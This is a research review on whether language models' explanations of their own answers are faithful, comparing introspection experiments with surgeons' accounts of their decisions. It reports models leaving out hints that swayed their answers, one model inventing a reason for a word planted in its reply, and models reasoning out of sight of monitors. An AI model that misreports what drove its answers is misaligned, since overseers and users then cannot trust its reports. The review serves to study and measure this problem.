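A model trained to explain itself may learn to describe how it used to behave, because the correct answers come from experiments on the original model and training then changes the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen.

Researchers recorded how removing hints changed Qwen3-8B's answers, then trained it to report these effects, keeping the training answers fixed throughout. To limit changes in its behaviour, they also penalised the model for answering the original questions differently from before. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, so they could test whether its explanations described the old behaviour or the new.

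Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. Removing the hint would change the original model's answer but not the trained model's, so an accurate explanation of one would be wrong for the other. On new questions where the accurate explanations differed like this, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging personal disputes and 63% in a task about refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this match *introspective coupling*.

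The coupling disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty. The model's behaviour then changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. They suspected that coupling requires the training answers to remain mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the answers at every step of training so that a chosen proportion matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or less, the explanations fitted neither the current model nor the original.

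Other results complicate this account. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour. These agreed with explanations of Qwen's original behaviour in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps random errors do more harm than another model's consistent differences. An experiment that varied training speed also produced evidence against the account, so agreement is probably not the only condition.

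The model also explained behaviour it had not been trained to explain. Guo and colleagues trained it to explain its answers to ordinary questions while teaching it to answer nonsense questions with no explanations attached. It correctly reported how hints affected its answers for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had practised and 79.8% of new ones.

They also copied the model's internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanations were at least partly grounded, as the preference reports of some of Atkinson and colleagues' models seem to have been. If most training answers are true of the model, it can learn them by reusing the process that produces its own answers, and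 its explanations will then change when that process does.

However, each model learned to explain only one kind of task, and the question always named the possible influence. The study also does not independently confirm Li and colleagues' result, because three researchers worked on both.

### Planting a concept

All these tests compare a model's reports with its behaviour. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead put a known pattern into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model noticed. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activity produced by the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

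Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, it never reported an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

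Lindsey checked several other explanations. One was that the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, but they did not do so with unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. Another was that the model claimed to notice a thought as an excuse to talk about bread, but it still detected 18% of injections when told it could discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. Meaningless random patterns had to be stronger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

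Other researchers have found the effect in models whose internals anyone can examine. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and signs of it in two larger models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms. Training models to prefer some answers over others seems to produce the ability. Before this training, the models reported injections as often when there were none as when there were. Refusal training may hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

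Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be noticing only that something is odd. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activity was unusual exactly when he had altered it, so a model that detected only oddness would have given the same answers as one that recognized an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. They could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because people outside Anthropic can't alter those models' internal activity.

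*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection, if the anomaly causes the report internally and the report doesn't simply put the anomaly into words. Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, and they point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever activity rose above a threshold. A smoke alarm responds to smoke in much the same way, and its warning is useful, but it can't explain what started the fire.

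The mechanism in Gemma fits this comparison fairly well. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on different parts of the model, in later layers, so a model can detect a disturbance without being able to name the concept.

### Noticing a state and knowing what it did

These experiments show that a model's report can sometimes depend on its internal activity, not only on the text it has read or written. But a self-explanation is also a claim about causes. Even if a model can detect the concept "bread" in its internal activity, that does not show it can identify whether the concept affected its answer to another question.

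In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model seems to have checked its earlier activity.

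That check is a kind of introspection, and it led the model to a false explanation. Lindsey had put the word there himself, regardless of the model's earlier activity. The people made a similar mistake when they explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected, although they had the photograph to go on, while the model had a planted trace of an intention.

To better test whether models can report their reasons, an experimenter would plant a concept that changes the answer to some questions but not others. The experimenter would ask each time whether the concept had made a difference, and compare the model's reports with those of a second model trained on the same results. A model that merely noticed the concept would give the same report whether or not the concept had changed its answer.

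## What a listener may infer from a self-explanation

A listener usually has only the explanation, the act it explains and what they already know about the speaker. Few listeners can plant a concept in the speaker's mind or train a second speaker for comparison. How much more evidence a listener needs depends on what they want the explanation for.

### Causes, predictions and standards

Suppose a surgeon performing a colonoscopy stops before reaching the far end of the bowel and says the patient wasn't tolerating the procedure. A trainee wants to know what made her stop, so he can notice it too. A nurse who will assist her tomorrow wants to know when she is likely to stop again. A hospital committee wants to know whether she was right to stop.

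The trainee needs evidence about causes, particularly whether she would have gone on if the patient had been comfortable. Nobody can repeat that examination, and comparing it with others shows only what usually makes her stop. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. Experiments can show how a change affects a model's average behaviour, but it is much harder to verify what the model would have done in a particular case. The problem is smaller when the effect is very large. If a model gives an answer 29 times in 30 with a hint and once in 30 without it, the hint must make the difference at least 28 times in 30. If the figures are 15 and 9, the hint may make the difference as few as 6 times in 30.

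A model's account of an influence may also be right on average but unreliable in single cases. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared what models wrote about an influence, such as a user's stated preference, with its effect on their choices. Influences the models decided to follow had larger effects, and those they rejected had a median effect of zero. But the effects varied widely within each group. Some of that variation was probably chance, because each comparison used only about eight responses with the influence and eight without.

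If the surgeon's past explanations have helped the nurse predict when the surgeon would stop, the nurse can keep using them, even if nobody knows whether they give the real cause.

The committee wants a justification more than an explanation. It needs to know whether the patient was in distress, whether that is a good enough reason to stop, and whether the surgeon applies the same reason to other patients. In the driving dilemma from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 said it would avoid active measures, then swerved when the men and women changed places. Anyone can object that it didn't keep to its principle, whatever caused either answer. But some standards are about causes. If a rule forbids the surgeon to let a patient's race affect her decision, giving a sound medical reason doesn't show that she obeyed it.

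Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate. A model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. Where the model decides, they want its explanations to help developers, regulators and the people affected audit and contest the decision. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a doctor can check an argument about a scan against the scan. The claim does hold for a developer who wants to repair the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes her for a road sign and reports that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for the fault in the wrong place.

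### What a mention and a silence are worth

A listener who wants to know about causes often has to judge whether a particular factor mattered from whether the speaker mentions it. Suppose that a factor sways 30% of someone's decisions. She mentions it in 25% of the decisions it sways and in 2% of the others. In 1,000 decisions, the numbers would be:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
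| Factor swayed the decision | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Factor made no difference | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

If she mentions the factor, the probability that it mattered rises from 30% to 75/89, or about 84%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 225/911, or about 25%. A mention is strong evidence here because she rarely mentions the factor when it didn't matter. She usually doesn't mention it even when it did, so her silence is only weak evidence.

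The asymmetry reverses for someone who mentions the factor too readily. If she mentions it in 95% of the decisions it influences and 50% of the others, a mention raises the probability that it influenced a decision only to 45%, but silence lowers that probability to 4%.

Let *m* be how often she mentions the factor when it mattered, and *f* how often she mentions it when it didn't. A mention multiplies the odds that the factor mattered by *m*/*f*, and silence divides them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *m*). As long as *m* is larger than *f*, a mention is stronger evidence than silence if *m* + *f* is less than 1, and weaker if the sum is more than 1.

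The starting probability also matters. If the factor swayed only 5% of the decisions made by the speaker in the table, her mentioning it would raise the probability that it swayed a particular decision to just 40%.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured both rates for 11 leading models. The models answered quiz questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and ended each response with a line naming whatever they had relied on, or "none". The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in the four attempts without it. Nine of the models named influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time.

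The other two models credited suggestions more often. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases where the suggestion influenced its answer and 23% of cases where it didn't. If suggestions influenced 30% of its answers, a mention would raise the probability of influence to 51%, and no mention would lower it to 20%. GPT-5 mini's rates were 71% and 65%, so under the same assumption a mention would raise the probability only to 32%, and no mention would lower it to 26%. These figures may overstate how informative both models' explanations are, because the cases without influence include those where the model rejected the suggestion, which a user can already see. The models may wrongly credit suggestions more often when the answer and the suggestion agree.

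A speaker can also mention one factor reliably and another unreliably. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) planted several kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. The table shows two of their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early reasoning model from Google.

| | A professor's opinion | A black square beside one option |
|---|---|---|
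| Cue changed the answer | 6% | 16% |
| Model credited the cue when it had changed the answer | 68% | 35% |
| Cue had changed the answer when the model credited it | 24% | 88% |

A listener should believe the model much more readily about the black square than about the professor. These figures imply that the model wrongly credited the professor in about 14% of the cases where his opinion made no difference, and the square in about 1% of the cases where it made no difference. A test that scored only the middle row would still rate the model as more faithful about the professor.

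Training can improve both rates. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on their own answers, correcting only the final line. The models' *balanced accuracy*, the average of their success rates with influential and uninfluential suggestions, rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. Guessing would score 50%. But training on users' suggestions alone made a model worse at crediting other kinds of information. When the researchers instead trained a model to admit influences in its reasoning, it scored 74% in its reasoning but 50% in its final answer, so someone who read only the answer could not have told whether a suggestion had influenced the model.

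### How far people and models are alike

People and models both lack access to some causes of what they do. Shoppers didn't know that position had affected their choice of stockings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it apparently hadn't used. But people's difficulty is partly that they forget, so it helps to ask them soon after they act. Asking soon matters less with a model, because it can usually reread the whole conversation when it explains itself.

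Surgeons and models also learn what good reasons sound like, surgeons from colleagues and textbooks, and models from human writing and then from training that rewards some answers over others. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one admitting a cue's influence and one leaving it out. GPT-4o preferred the response that left out the cue 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the pair. If the programs that score models in training favor the same kind of response, models learn to leave out such influences. Chua and Evans also suspect that models treat some influences as more acceptable to mention. Models often credited a professor, but almost never admitted changing their answer because a user had asked "Are you sure?". People may be selective in the same way, since a surgeon can more comfortably say that she followed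 a colleague's advice than that she was in a hurry.

The parallel is weaker for checking the explanation. It is easy to rerun a model with one word changed, and simulators allow something similar with people. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthetists worked through four simulated emergencies and gave an interview after each. An experimenter could change one feature of an emergency for half the participants, but this would compare different people. If the same participant went through both versions, they would remember the first.

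Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal activity far more precisely than a person's, but the tools that CHIVE tested didn't improve predictions of what models would do.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so tests in one laboratory are evidence about copies elsewhere, at least with similar prompts. Tests of one surgeon are much weaker evidence about another. But a company may replace its model within months, and testing then has to start again.

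Human speakers have an advantage because their bodies and much of their history are like the listener's. Another surgeon knows what it feels like when the tube meets resistance, what the screen shows and how fast a hand can react. She can reject some accounts as impossible and recognise others from experience. This helps her judge what a colleague could have noticed more than why the colleague acted. Nisbett and Bellows's observers had much in common with the participants, yet made the same mistakes about what had influenced the participants' judgments.

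A model's explanation can mislead people by sounding familiar. "I carried the 1" sounds right to them because that is how they add, but the model may have added differently. A closely related model might judge the explanation better than a person could, since such models describe each other's activity well.

A listener can also expect a surgeon who gives a reason to stand by it next week. A model may start its next conversation with no record of the reason it gave, so any standard has to apply to the people who deploy it. Holding them to that standard is harder if they can't find out how the model reaches its decisions. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can scrutinise undermines accountability.

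### Should models' explanations count as evidence?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not good evidence of what caused an answer unless someone has verified it. By their definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, but it doesn't have to describe every internal step.

They think researchers often ignore this requirement. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, based on excerpts. It labeled 21.7% as relying on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. The figure was 40% for medical papers, though there were only 35 of these.

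Barez and colleagues don't want people to stop reading chains of thought, and they distinguish between kinds of failure. If a model invents arguments for an answer it took from a hint, its account is actively misleading. If it makes an error in its written steps and silently corrects it, the answer may still be right even though the written steps are wrong. If it uses a shortcut without writing it down, the account may be incomplete without being false.

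*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests based on hints exaggerate the problem. A hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it, and other tests often classify such chains as faithful. Models also mention hints more often when they can write more. These findings are a good reason not to call a whole account unfaithful because of one omission, though a reader who needed to know about the hint still wouldn't learn about it from that account.

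According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, most chains of thought are faithful, but they are better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. An obvious mistake in the reasoning is a stronger reason to distrust the answer than tidy reasoning is to trust it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends explanations on the grounds that they help people predict what a model will do, and reports that models' chains of thought help too. Barez and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the explanations are faithful, since a wrong account can still lead to good predictions. Someone who only wants to know what the model will say about the next patient can ignore this dispute, but not the minority of explanations that misled every predictor, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences.

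A model can make its explanation easier to check by saying what change to the question would have changed its answer. The listener can then make that change and see whether the answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to propose changes that worked only because they were much larger than necessary, which tells the listener little about what would have been just enough to change the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing changes that altered their decisions. But a prompt that steered models towards human-like rationales produced smaller, more convincing changes that worked less often. The study concludes that such explanations are useful evidence of what a model relies on, but don't give direct access to its reasoning.

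Others want an experiment behind every causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues say researchers should ideally test such claims by changing the model's prompt or its internal activity, though they admit it is often hard to design a change that isolates one cause. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that even experiments inside a model can mislead without the right control. In that study, a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

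Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that the models nevertheless used the expert's opinion when they explained themselves. In the most promising case, a pattern in one model's activity closely tracked which answer the expert had named, and altering it changed what the model was about to write. But a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which no longer tracked the expert's answer, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore depended little on the expert's answer. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but this result is hard to interpret because the real and scrambled alterations differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the models' access to the cause is "not established", since they could have used it in a way the tests missed.

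It is reasonable to demand an experiment from someone who claims to know what caused an answer, but it would be excessive to demand one from a doctor who uses a model's explanation as a list of points to check. An experimenter can also use the explanation to decide what to change first. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so relying on the text alone may become riskier.

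### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgeons often have to explain their decisions to trainees while they work. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, all well regarded as teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later asked each surgeon detailed questions about every decision in the procedure. The researchers turned the answers into checklists and compared them with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

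| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar results for a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. When three experts taught the procedure, they left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They described how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Detailed interview questions raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%.

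Sullivan and colleagues think the surgeons had lost access to the missing steps as their skill became automatic. But the surgeons could describe many of these steps when asked, so they may simply not have thought to mention them. Some items on the colonoscopy checklist, such as obtaining the patient's consent, may have seemed too obvious to say. Others, such as choosing a wire loop to remove a growth, might not have come up because they matter only for some patients. Both studies were very small.

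But the checklists contain only what surgeons eventually managed to put into words. If a surgeon judges how hard to push by a feeling in her fingers that she has never noticed, that feeling won't be on any list. The true omissions could therefore be larger than these figures.

The interviews also don't show that the added steps are the ones that guide the surgeon. A surgeon asked "How did you know when to stop pushing?" may give a textbook answer. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on such interviews had a large benefit (0.87 standard deviations). This is a good reason to use the interviews in training, but a textbook answer could help a trainee just as much as an accurate account of what guided the surgeon.

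These surgeons described 25% to 43% of their decisions, so a trainee shouldn't assume that a check is unnecessary because his teacher didn't mention it, and a committee investigating an injury shouldn't take a surgeon's failure to mention a check as strong evidence that she didn't make it. A recording of the operation would be better evidence. The studies are less helpful in judging what surgeons do mention, because they report how often surgeons left out real steps but not how often they described steps that played no part. Researchers could measure this with a simulator. If a surgeon says she stopped because the patient's heart rate rose, she could repeat the procedure some weeks later with a steady heart rate and everything else the same, to see whether she still stops.
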